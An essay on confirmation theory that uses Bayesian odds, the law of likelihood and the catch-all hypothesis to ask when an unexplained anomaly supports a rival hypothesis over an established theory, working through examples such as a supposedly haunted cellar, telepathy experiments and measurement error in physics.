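# Whether an unexplained anomaly supports a rival hypothesis against a well-supported theory

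## The argument from an anomaly, and the terms needed to judge it

An anomaly is an observation that an accepted theory contradicts, makes improbable or has not yet explained. Anomalies turn up in every kind of investigation, from astronomy to police work. Many have ordinary causes, but a few have been the first sign that the accepted theory was wrong. Because of those few, people often present an anomaly as evidence for a rival theory, even one with almost nothing else in its favour. Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies when observations support hypotheses and by how much, supplies the tools for judging whether the anomaly does support the rival.

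Suppose a couple lock up their house and go away for the weekend. At three in the morning, their hallway camera records the cellar door swinging open with nobody near it. When they get home, they find that the latch works, and they can't find a draught. One of them concludes that the house is haunted, reasoning that nothing ordinary explains the door opening but a ghost would, so the recording is evidence of a ghost.

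Conspiracy theories often use the same form of argument. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes that they claim to explain facts that the official story contradicts or leaves out. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) calls such facts "errant data". But plenty of good science also began with someone trying to explain data that didn't fit, so if the haunted house argument is flawed, the flaw must lie in its particular steps and not in its general form.

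Four letters make the steps easier to discuss.

- T is the established theory, the one with the stronger record of successful predictions and explanations. In the house, T is the view that doors move only when something physical moves them.
- R is the rival hypothesis, a specific alternative to T that has little independent support. Here R is the claim that a ghost opened the door.
- A stands for the auxiliary assumptions: the claims about instruments, conditions, other causes and calculations that T needs in order to predict anything. The couple assume that the latch had caught, that the air was still, that the house was empty and that the camera works.
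- E is the anomaly itself, the door opening at three in the morning.

T implies that the cellar door will stay shut only when combined with A, which is easy to overlook. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a white cell count helps a doctor judge a diagnosis only when combined with claims about how each disorder affects white cells. Those claims may be wrong. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, credit the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem with seeing in 1905 that auxiliary assumptions are fallible conjectures, just like the hypothesis under test.

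### Contradicted, improbable, or merely unexplained

"The theory can't explain this" may mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in how much they threaten T.

The strongest claim is that E contradicts a prediction. T and A together imply that E will not happen, but it does, so at least one of them must be false. If A were certain, T would have to be false. But A is rarely certain. If there is some chance that the latch had not caught, then the door could have opened even though T is true, which makes E improbable under T rather than impossible.

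In other cases T allows E but makes it improbable. Ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads about once in a thousand tries. As Hájek and Joyce note, no pattern of heads and tails is incompatible with a fair coin, so ten heads cannot refute the coin's fairness outright. The low probability alone does not count against fairness either, because every sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has the same probability. Ten heads look suspicious because another hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, makes them certain.

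The weakest claim is that E is merely unexplained so far, meaning that T gives no reason to expect either E or its absence. Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism* uses an example to show that such a fact can still count against T. A detective is investigating a businessman's death, which may have been an accident, suicide or murder. She learns that shortly before he died he signed a will leaving everything to his niece. The accident hypothesis implies nothing about wills either way, but the will still counts against it, because a man planning suicide might want to provide for his niece, and a niece who stood to inherit might have a motive for murder. An unexplained fact is evidence against T if, and only if, some rival makes the fact more probable than T does.

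Keeley's later article, *Conspiracy theorists are not the problem; Conspiracy liars are* (2024), divides errant data into the "contradictory" and the "unaccounted for". This report adds a third category, the improbable, because many real anomalies belong there once we admit that A might be false.

### The argument in numbered steps

Written out in full, the argument from an anomaly runs as follows.

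1. E occurred as reported.
2. T, and not one of the auxiliary assumptions in A, is at fault.
3. R makes E more probable than T does.
4. So E favours R over T.
5. So R deserves belief, or at least more belief than T.

Premise 1 fails if the camera's clock was wrong or someone edited the footage. In an article on conspiracy liars, Keeley writes that conspiracy theories can start from lies and "fabricated facts" as well as from errant data. If an argument starts from a lie or a fabricated fact, there is no anomaly to explain.

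Premise 2 can be hard to settle even when nobody disputes the data. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, looked for an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they looked for, Vulcan, did not exist. The short post *Are you looking for Neptune or Vulcan?* recommends first asking what would make both the data point and the theory correct. That is a sensible place to start, though the search for Vulcan shows that the question may have no good answer.

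Premise 3 compares two probabilities, so showing that T made E improbable does not establish it. R may have made E even more improbable. Skillful Reasoning gives an example in which the only two hypotheses under consideration start at 50 per cent each. The first gives an event a probability of 80 per cent, and the second gives it 90 per cent. If the event happens, the first hypothesis drops to about 47 per cent, although it predicted the event correctly. If the event does not happen, the first hypothesis rises to about 67 per cent, although its prediction failed, because it gave that outcome a probability of 20 per cent and the second gave it only 10 per cent.

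Step 4 follows from premise 3 by the principle that an observation supports one hypothesis more strongly than another exactly when the observation is more probable under the first. Hájek and Joyce call this principle the Law of Likelihood. Philosophers have proposed many numerical measures of support, some of which violate this law. But Bayes's theorem fixes how far E should shift the balance between R and T whichever measure one prefers, so the dispute matters less than it might seem.

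Step 5, however, does not follow from step 4, and much bad reasoning about anomalies consists of moving from one to the other without noticing. Someone can accept every premise, agree that the recording favours the ghost hypothesis, and still be right to think that there is no ghost.

### Bayes's theorem in odds form

Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Its simplest form for comparing two hypotheses uses odds instead of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favour, which should win about seven of every twelve such races and lose the other five.

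A medical test shows how the rule works. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), the hypothesis under test has a probability of 0.5 per cent. If the hypothesis is that a person has a disease, this means that 0.5 per cent of people have it. The test comes out positive for 99 per cent of people who have the disease and 2 per cent of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 50 are ill, and nearly all of them test positive. Of the 9,950 who are well, 2 per cent, or 199 people, also test positive. The odds that someone with a positive result is ill are therefore roughly 1 to 4, so a patient who has just tested positive is probably healthy.

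The positive result made illness much more probable. Before the test, the odds of illness were 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A positive result is 49.5 times as probable for an ill person as for a healthy one (99 per cent divided by 2 per cent). Multiplying the original odds by 49.5 gives about 1 to 4, the same answer as the head count.

That multiplication is the whole rule. For R and T it reads:

P(R | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | T)] × [P(R) / P(T)]

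The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | R) is the probability of E if R is true. Statisticians call this the likelihood of R on E. The first fraction in square brackets, the likelihood ratio, shows which hypothesis the observation favours and how strongly. The second is the prior odds, the odds before taking E into account, and the left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds afterwards.

The formula follows from Bayes's theorem, which gives P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E), and likewise for T. Dividing the equation for R by the equation for T cancels P(E). This helps because P(E), the probability of the observation taking every possible hypothesis into account, is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

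How strongly E supports R against T depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. If E has a probability of 80 per cent under R and 4 per cent under T, the likelihood ratio is 20. If the probabilities are 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the ratio is still 20, and E supports R against T just as strongly, even though E is improbable under R.

In the cellar door example, suppose T was 1,000 times as probable as R before the weekend, an assumption that favours R, the ghost hypothesis. If the door's opening is 20 times as probable if R is true as if T is, the likelihood ratio of 20 is fairly strong evidence, and it cuts the odds in favour of T from 1,000 to 1 to 50 to 1. If T and R are the only possibilities, R's probability rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Steps 1 to 4 all hold, but step 5 fails badly. For R to become as probable as T, the observation would have to be 1,000 times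 as probable under R as under T. For T's probability to fall below 1 per cent, the observation would have to be more than about 100,000 times as probable under R.

Nobody can measure these prior odds precisely. *Inductive Logic* lists the factors that affect them: how simple a hypothesis is, whether it is ad hoc (made to fit one observation, with no independent support), whether it has a reasonable causal mechanism, and how common the thing it proposes is known to be. It uses a range of values to allow for the imprecision. The table applies a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of R to several different prior odds, again assuming that T and R are the only candidates.

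| Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of R, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 for T | 2 to 1 for R | 9% → 67% |
| 100 to 1 for T | 5 to 1 for T | 1% → 17% |
| 1,000 to 1 for T | 50 to 1 for T | 0.1% → 2% |
| 10,000 to 1 for T | 500 to 1 for T | 0.01% → 0.2% |

Someone unsure whether T starts out a hundred or ten thousand times as probable as R can still be confident that T remains more probable after the anomaly. But two people who agree about the likelihoods can end up favoring different theories if one starts at 10 to 1 in favor of T and the other at 1,000 to 1. They then disagree about T's earlier record and R's initial plausibility, and studying the anomaly further will not resolve that.

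### Favouring a hypothesis and establishing it

The word "confirms" obscures the difference between steps 4 and 5 because it has two senses, which Hájek and Joyce call incremental and absolute confirmation. E incrementally confirms R if it raises R's probability, and absolutely confirms R if R's probability given E is above some threshold of at least one half. In their example, a positive test for AIDS is incremental evidence that the patient has AIDS, though a false positive may still be the more likely explanation.

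Rudolf Carnap argued that even Carl Gustav Hempel, who helped to found modern confirmation theory in the 1940s, confused the two senses. Hempel held that one observation cannot confirm two incompatible hypotheses. This is right for absolute confirmation, since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more probable than not, but it is wrong for incremental confirmation. *Confirmation* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a counterexample. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection of unknown origin, bacteria become a less likely cause, so the failure lends some support to each of several viral diagnoses, even if at most one of them is correct. An anomaly can likewise support many rivals to T at once, including hypotheses about ghosts and burglars.

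Step 5 also contains two conclusions of different strength. "R deserves more belief than T" requires only that the posterior odds favour R. "R deserves belief" requires that R be more probable than all the alternatives combined, including hypotheses that nobody has thought of. The "catch-all" is philosophers' term for the hypothesis that T is false and something not yet specified is true. If a dramatic observation left T at 20 per cent, R at 30 per cent and the catch-all at 50 per cent, R would be more probable than T but still probably false.

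The catch-all is hard to calculate with, because a hypothesis with no content gives no definite probability to E. But *Inductive Logic* shows that if R's probability is calculated using only the hypotheses on the list, adding the missing ones cannot raise it. The ghost's 2 per cent was calculated as though T and R were the only candidates, so it is an upper limit.

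## Why a theory's failure to explain something need not support a given rival

Premise 3 is that R makes E more probable than T does. People who argue from anomalies often omit it. They show at length that T can't account for E and then turn straight to R, as though any credibility T loses must go to R.

Under the law of likelihood, an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, so showing that it is improbable under one theory is not enough to support a rival. The philosopher Ian Hacking set out the law in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall later built an account of evidence on it. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, illustrates it with a company that tries a tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. The test is positive for 997 of the people with tuberculosis and 2 of the others,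 so a positive result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1, whether the disease is common or rare. The company could not have calculated that ratio from the people with tuberculosis alone. If 997 of the others had also tested positive, a positive result would be no evidence either way.

Royall concluded that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis". Mayo (2014), in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, quotes that line and objects to the law of likelihood because a comparison doesn't tell her whether she has evidence for or against either hypothesis. But the argument from an anomaly draws a conclusion about R and T together, so it needs the comparison. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. His doubt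 is about comparing ratios across cases, and within a single case the ratio still shows which hypothesis the data favour.

### How a theory can fail and still do better than its rival

Suppose an instrument gives whole-number readings from 1 to 100. T's predictions follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so a reading of 50 has a probability of about 4 per cent and a reading of 39 about 2 per cent. R is the hypothesis that an unknown force also affects the readings. Since R does not specify what the force does, it gives each of the 100 readings a probability of 1 per cent.

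The instrument reads 39. This reading favours T over R by two to one, even though T made it improbable, nobody can explain why it came up, and it is compatible with R. If R and T had each started with a probability of one half, R's probability would now be one third. On these numbers, every reading from 34 to 66 favours T.

R is compatible with 39 only because it is compatible with every outcome, so its probability is spread over all of them. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an online tutorial, makes the same point with two early theorists of gravity. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want to do. It explains a falling rock, a rising rock and anything else equally well, so it in effect gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Grek's theory gives falling a probability of 95 per cent and rising 2.5 per cent. When the rock falls, this favours Grek's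 theory by nearly three to one.

Grek took a risk, because a rising rock would have counted against her theory by about 13 to 1. A vague rival gains in the same way when a precise theory goes badly wrong. If the instrument had read 20, that reading would have had a probability of about 0.04 per cent under T and 1 per cent under R, so it would have favoured R by more than 20 to 1. Such an anomaly would support R over T, but it would give the same support to every other hypothesis that makes all 100 readings equally likely, so it would be no reason to prefer R to any of them.

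The ghost in the cellar is also a vague rival. The couple would have trouble defending the supposed likelihood ratio of 20 in the ghost's favour, because they would need a view about what ghosts do. A ghost might knock on the pipes, chill a room, move a chair, or do nothing. Unless the couple have some reason, apart from the recording, to think that ghosts open cellar doors, the door's opening is improbable under R as well. Like T, R predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions, and R's are usually less well supported.

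Some statisticians and philosophers would object to an earlier step in the couple's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views on which we should compare hypotheses only when their likelihoods are completely objective. Nobody has compared the cellar doors of many haunted houses with those of many ordinary ones, so a likelihoodist would say the couple have no likelihood ratio to report.

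### Predicting the anomaly, allowing it and fitting it

R's supporters can do better than 1 per cent by making R more specific. Whether this helps them depends on where they got the specifics.

Suppose earlier experiments, unrelated to this instrument, had already established the strength of the force, and a force of that strength should produce a reading of 38, 39 or 40, each with a probability of 30 per cent. The reading of 39 then favours R over T by 15 to 1. This is a success for R because its supporters could not adjust it to fit the reading.

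Now suppose someone sees the 39 first and then proposes a force of exactly the strength needed to produce it. This version of R gives the reading a probability of 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1 in its favour, which is higher than the ratio for the genuine prediction.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the term "sure-thing hypothesis" for a hypothesis made to give the data a probability of 1, according to Schiffels's *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives* (2017). Anyone can make one for any data. Schiffels uses an experiment in which 100 tosses of a coin yield 55 heads and 45 tails. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence had a probability of 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. If the coin was bound to produce that sequence, the probability was 1. The data therefore favour the sure-thing hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of about 10^30, yet nobody should believe that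 hypothesis. Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) begins its case against the law of likelihood with "maximally likely alternatives" of this kind.

A coin can produce 2^100 different sequences of 100 tosses, so there are 2^100 hypotheses of the form "it had to be this sequence". Before the tosses, nothing singled out the sequence that came up, so its hypothesis had only an equal share of whatever small prior probability the whole family deserved. Choosing the hypothesis that matches the result multiplies the likelihood by 2^100 but also divides the prior by 2^100, so the two effects cancel.

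The same thing happens with the instrument. Suppose T starts at 90 per cent and R at 1 per cent, with the other 9 per cent left for hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Suppose also that the force could have any of 100 equally plausible strengths, one for each reading. The strength that produces 39 then starts at 0.01 per cent. We get the odds after the reading by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gives to 39 and comparing the products. T gives 39 a probability of 2 per cent, so its product is 1.8 per cent.

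| Version of R | Prior | Probability of reading 39 | Product | Odds for T afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force of unknown strength | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 180 to 1 |
| Strength chosen afterwards to give 39 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 180 to 1 |
| Strength fixed by earlier experiments | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 6 to 1 |

T began 90 times as probable as R. After the reading it is 180 times as probable, whether R's supporters leave the force vague or fit it to the data. Only the version of R with independent support becomes more probable, and the increase is large.

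The cancellation is exact only because nothing made the fitted strength more plausible than the other 99. If separate evidence had made that strength ten times as plausible as the average one, the odds for T afterwards would be 18 to 1 instead of 180 to 1. So a critic who charges that someone built a hypothesis to fit the data also has to ask how many other hypotheses its inventor could have built just as easily if the data had come out differently.

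When the hypothesis was proposed matters less than people tend to think. Astronomers had known about the unexplained 43 seconds of arc a century in Mercury's motion for more than fifty years when Einstein worked out general relativity. It still counted heavily in his favour because, as Arbital notes, the equations gave the right figure in their simplest form. He had not tuned anything to produce it. Conversely, if someone had drawn the number 39 out of a hat the day before, the guess would have been lucky, but the corresponding force would still have had a prior probability of 0.01 per cent.

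Advance prediction is useful mainly because it stops people from waiting for the result before deciding what their theory predicts. In the tutorial, Thag watches a rock fall and then says his theory gave falling a probability of 100 per cent. Grek suspects he would have said the same about rising if the rock had risen. When she makes him give his probabilities beforehand, he assigns 100 per cent to both, which breaks the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

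A detailed hypothesis can overcome the penalty for its added detail, but it usually needs more than one observation to do so. Later in the tutorial, Galileo predicts the time a ball takes to fall from a tower, and the result favours his law over Aristotle's vaguer one by 4.5 to 1. Aristotle replies that a law with so many precise parts might deserve a penalty of 20 bits. Each bit halves the odds, so 20 bits cut them by a factor of about a million. One fall is far too little evidence to offset that penalty, but ten equally successful falls would be enough. A rival that somebody built around a single anomaly has no other observations to offset its penalty.

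### Where the lost probability goes

Nothing so far settles how much damage the reading does to T itself. That depends largely on the remaining 9 per cent, the catch-all.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who made significance tests a standard tool of science, treated a result that is very improbable under a hypothesis as evidence against it. He reasoned, "Either an exceedingly rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* adds that some alternative must make E more probable, as in the example of the businessman's will. By Bayes's theorem, E lowers T's probability if P(E | T) is lower than P(E), the average over all the hypotheses, and raises it if P(E | T) is higher.

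Suppose that the hypotheses nobody has thought of give the reading of 39 an average probability of 20 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of reading 39 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 90% | 2% | 50% |
| R, with a force of unknown strength | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Catch-all | 9% | 20% | 50% |

T has gone from near certainty to an even chance, but R has also become less probable, losing almost three quarters of its initial 1 per cent. Even if R had given the reading a probability of 5 per cent, more than twice what T gave it, R's own probability would have risen only from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Nearly all the probability T lost has gone to alternatives that nobody has described.

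The 20 per cent is invented, and no one could measure the real figure. Sober asks how probable it is that the orbit of Uranus would have a certain shape if Newton's theory is false and there are seven planets. There is no good answer, because "Newton's theory is false" does not imply anything about how planets move. If the catch-all gave the reading a probability of only 1 per cent, T would rise to about 95 per cent, so the effect of an anomaly on T can be very uncertain. The odds between T and R are free of this uncertainty because they depend only on the priors and likelihoods of T and R. The vague R loses to T by two to one whatever probability the catch-all gives the reading.

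The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the history of science calls for reserving a generous amount of probability for the catch-all. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence of the day supported about as well a theory that nobody had thought of. Darwin, for instance, explained heredity by supposing that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both carry copies of the same inherited material.

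People who cite an anomaly against T may quote Stanford, since he argued against confidence in established theories. But his argument doesn't help them establish R. If scientists have often failed to think of the correct theory, then the fact that R is the only proposed alternative is weak evidence that R is correct. Inferring R from T's failure is reasonable only when someone has a complete list of the alternatives.

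Much of the catch-all may also be close to T. Novella (2010) points out in *The Context of Anecdotes and Anomalies* that scientists revise theories to deal with anomalies all the time, with revisions ranging from minor tweaks to wholesale replacement. Arbital notes that when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the error showed that there ought to be a better model, but not that this model had to be non-Newtonian.

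### Unexplained and unexplainable

In the instrument example, everybody knows what probability T gives to E, but in real disputes often nobody has worked this out. "T can't explain E" may mean only that no one has explained E with T so far. Novella lists "confusing currently unexplained with unexplainable" among the fallacies of what he calls anomaly hunting.

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys gives an example from gravity in *Theory of Probability* (1939), in a passage that *Alternatives and Models* (2025) reprints. Newton's law accounted for the main features of the planets' motions, but Newton did not explain a slow drift of Jupiter and Saturn from their expected positions. The drift takes about 880 years to complete a cycle and shifts Saturn by up to 2,908 seconds of arc, or about 0.8 of a degree, which is more than the apparent width of the full moon. A century later Laplace explained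 it using the same law. Five of Jupiter's orbits take almost exactly as long as two of Saturn's, so small gravitational pulls between the planets recur in nearly the same places and add up over centuries. Before Laplace, it was true that Newton's theory had not explained the drift, but it would have been wrong to conclude that it could not.

A long failure to explain something is still some evidence that the theory can't explain it. Under the law of likelihood, we weigh it by comparing how probable the failure would be if T could eventually explain E with how probable it would be if T could not. Suppose half of the puzzles that a theory eventually solves take longer than ten years. Ten years of failure are then only twice as probable if the theory can't solve the puzzle as if it can. If just one in twenty of the solved puzzles takes longer than a century, a century of failure is 20 times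 as probable if the theory can't solve the puzzle as if it can. These figures assume that competent people kept trying, and the failure is almost no evidence if nobody did.

A complicated event will almost certainly leave a few details unexplained even if the ordinary account is right. Novella argues that conspiracy theorists assume, without saying so, that every aspect of the event would be easy to explain if there had been no conspiracy. People who think NASA faked the Moon landings search the Apollo photographs for anything they can't immediately explain, and they find it, as they probably would in any large set of photographs taken in unfamiliar conditions. If T already makes some such oddities nearly certain, R cannot make them much more likely.

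Novella goes a little too far in the other direction when he writes that anomalies "by themselves" are not evidence for any particular conclusion. He allows that a new hypothesis which resolves an anomaly is plausible and interesting, but he wants validated predictions before treating it as more than that. By the law of likelihood, an anomaly already supports a hypothesis that makes it more probable than competing hypotheses do. Testing further predictions can add to that support and help show whether the hypothesis resolves the anomaly or was merely fitted to it.

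### Finding fault with a theory when no rival is available

Jeffreys asked whether it is "of the slightest use to reject a hypothesis" before we have some idea of what to put in its place. A theory that accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the data is still valuable for prediction, even if the other 10 per cent is more than it should leave unexplained. If we reject it without a replacement, we have no rule at all. He used the history of gravity as support. At any date, he argued, a modern significance test would have rejected every law of gravitation then available. Yet by the time physicists adopted Einstein's modification, he wrote, Newton's law fitted the observations 300 times as closely as it had in Newton's lifetime.

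Jaynes (2003), who dedicated *Probability Theory* to Jeffreys, argues similarly in the book's "Digression on alternative hypotheses". He says that unless T makes E impossible, we can't determine how far E counts against T until someone specifies the alternatives, however improbable E is under T. One of his examples comes from 1710, when the physician John Arbuthnot reported that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of 82 successive years. If boys and girls were equally probable, the probability of that run was 1 in 2^82, or roughly 1 in 5 million billion billion. Arbuthnot took it as evidence of divine providence.

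Jaynes objected that divine providence gives no definite probability to a surplus of boys. Exactly equal numbers every year would, if anything, have looked more like supernatural control. A more ordinary explanation is that the chance of a boy is slightly over one half, in which case we should expect a surplus in a large city in every one of the 82 years. The run of surpluses was powerful evidence against equal chances, but it supported this explanation rather than providence.

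The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory could fail even if nobody had a better one, though he wanted the contrary result to be repeatable. A contradicted prediction is enough to show that T or one of its auxiliary assumptions is false. Jaynes could agree with much of this, since he made an exception for observations that a theory rules out. Cases are harder when T only makes E improbable, or when nobody has a serious alternative to T.

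Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that statisticians routinely find fault with models in such cases, and should. They describe a study of how income affects voting in the United States. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. The researchers plotted its predictions against the survey answers for each income group in each state and saw that the model did not fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that income divides voters far more sharply in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model did not fit either, especially once they wanted separate estimates for ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

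They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. They say everyone in social science agrees that all the models in use are false, so the useful question is where a model goes wrong. They also point out that comparing the models with each other can't reveal a fault that all of them share. In the instrument example, a calculation that included only T and the vague R would put T at more than 99 per cent after the reading of 39, however well some third hypothesis might have predicted that reading.

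A follower of Jaynes might reply that the researchers did have an alternative in mind, because they plotted the data by state and by income, which is a good way to reveal that the effect of income varies between states but a poor way to reveal most other things. This is partly right. Anyone who checks a model has to decide which departures to look for, and that decision reflects some idea of how the model might be wrong. But such an idea is much less than a rival theory with a prior probability and definite predictions. Gelman and Shalizi seem right that people can have good grounds to distrust a model before they have anything better. Jeffreys's advice also still holds, because people can distrust a model and keep using it until they find something better, and the researchers improved theirs by extending it.

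A model's failure need not support a particular rival explanation. Suppose someone had claimed that the first voting model's failure was evidence of electoral fraud. The failure was real, and the researchers were right to doubt the model, but letting the effect of income vary between states fixed the problem. The survey data would have supported the fraud claim only if they showed a pattern that fraud made more probable than ordinary differences between states did.

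## Whether the anomaly is real: faulty measurements, chance and wrong calculations

The calculations about the instrument that read 39 depend on taking the reading at face value. But investigators usually have only a report of E, such as a number in a logbook, a recording or a published graph. T may be true and the report may be the result of an error in the measuring, the recording or the arithmetic. Whatever credibility T loses because of the report is divided between this explanation and R, and this explanation usually gets the larger share when R is very improbable to begin with.

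### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In "Queer uses for probability theory", a chapter of *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes asks how strongly we believe that a Mr Smith could guess, every time, which number someone else had written down. He rejects zero as too dogmatic, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Instead, he uses a method from the statistician I. J. Good, imagining how much evidence would leave him thoroughly unsure and working backwards. He put the odds of extrasensory perception at about 1 to 10 billion. If the numbers ran from one to ten, ten correct guesses in a row would bring him to even odds, provided that luck and extrasensory perception were the only possibilities.

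The next part of the chapter, *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, discusses an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 trials, luck should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the report, she made 9,410, a success rate of 25.4 per cent, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected rate. The data favour the hypothesis that she had telepathic powers of just that strength over the hypothesis of luck by a factor of about 10^136. If these were the only two hypotheses, then even with starting odds of 1 to 10 billion for telepathy, its probability would have more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

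Jaynes still did not believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, and he argued that this was consistent. The calculation leaves out other possible explanations for the report. Someone may have made mistakes in the records, or Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. The researchers may have left out her bad days, or made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Any of them could have produced the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so we can't use the score to tell telepathy from deception. Telepathy could become probable only if its prior probability were higher than that of all the deceptions combined, and Jaynes thought each deception alone was more probable than telepathy.

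A more impressive score would not have helped, because it would have made luck even less credible and shifted nearly all of the lost probability to deception. More trials of the same kind would not have helped either, since a hidden mirror would work for every card. Jaynes notes that Laplace saw the same effect two centuries ago in reports of miracles, which make it more probable that the people telling them are mistaken or lying.

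### What a striking reading does to the probabilities

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary laboratory measurement. Suppose R starts with a probability of one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that T is true but the measurement contains an unnoticed error. The probability that T is true and the measurement is sound is then about 99 per cent.

Let E be a reading at least five standard deviations above T's prediction, which physicists call a five-sigma result. If T is true and random errors follow a bell curve, a sound measurement will give a reading this high about three times in 10 million. Suppose E is certain if R is true, and one in a hundred undetected errors is large enough, and in the right direction, to produce E. As before, we multiply each prior by the corresponding likelihood and compare the products.

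| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of E | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.000001 | 1.0% |
| T true, measurement sound | 99% | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.3% |
| T true, undetected error | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 98.7% |

R is now nearly ten thousand times as probable as it was, but its probability is still only 1 per cent. Almost all the rest is the probability of error. Someone who ignored error and compared only the first two rows would have given R a probability of 77 per cent.

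Now suppose the reading had been seven sigma from the prediction, which a sound measurement would produce by chance about once in a trillion times. If an undetected error is still as likely to give that reading, R stays at 1 per cent. However improbable chance becomes, R's probability can't exceed

P(R) / [P(R) + P(error) × P(E | error)]

which is about 1 per cent on these figures. A weaker result has a different explanation. At three sigma, which chance produces about once in 740 measurements, there is a 93 per cent probability that T is true and the measurement sound, while error gets 7 per cent and R less than 0.1 per cent. So a small anomaly is most probably chance and a large one is most probably a mistake. Chance becomes a better explanation still if people have looked in many places for something odd.

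### How often careful measurements disagree

The 1 per cent chance of error was invented, but there are data on how often measurements go badly wrong. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Every quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined uncertainty. If scientists stated their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, about one pair in 1.8 million would differ by more than five sigma.

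| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 sigma | More than 5 sigma | More than 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically none |

The bell curve predicts the frequency of small disagreements fairly well, but it underestimates the frequency of large ones by a factor of tens of thousands or more. Old or careless work does not explain this. The laboratory comparisons had the most large disagreements, although 93 per cent of those data were less than 16 years old. Scientists also did no better on quantities that matter more. Among measurements of fundamental constants, such as the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, 7.8 per cent of pairs differed by more than five sigma. Bailey estimates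 that about one result in a thousand will be a five-sigma outlier even when the best scientists measure well-understood things by similar methods.

These figures suggest that the worked example favoured R too much. It put the chance of an undetected error producing the anomaly at 1 in 10,000 (1 per cent times 1 per cent). In particle physics, 2.4 per cent of pairs of measurements differ by more than five sigma. If we blame the two measurements equally and count only errors in one direction, each has roughly a 0.6 per cent chance of being wrong by that much. On this crude estimate, the probability of R rises only to about 1 in 6,000.

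The faults that people did trace varied widely. In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for the gravitational constant 50 sigma from the accepted one. The team took eight years to find the cause, which was a plausible but false assumption about one component. Several half-lives measured at the American standards institute disagreed with everyone else's because a ring that held the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of less than one unit, when the true value was about 31.

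### What replication adds

Suppose a second team measures the same quantity with different equipment and a different method, and also finds a reading at least five sigma above T's prediction. On the original figures, R starts with a probability of one in a million. Each measurement has its own 1 per cent chance of an undetected error, and one in a hundred such errors would produce a reading this high. The probability that both measurements would go wrong in this way is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000, or one in 100 million. That is a hundredth of R's starting probability, so R is now about 99 per cent probable.

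This depends on the two measurements being independent. If both teams used the same faulty clock, the second reading would agree with the first whether or not R was true. The table shows what happens to R when the second team would have repeated some proportion of the first team's errors.

| Share of the first team's errors that the second would repeat | R after both readings agree |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
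| One in ten | 9% |
| One in a hundred | 50% |
| None | 99% |

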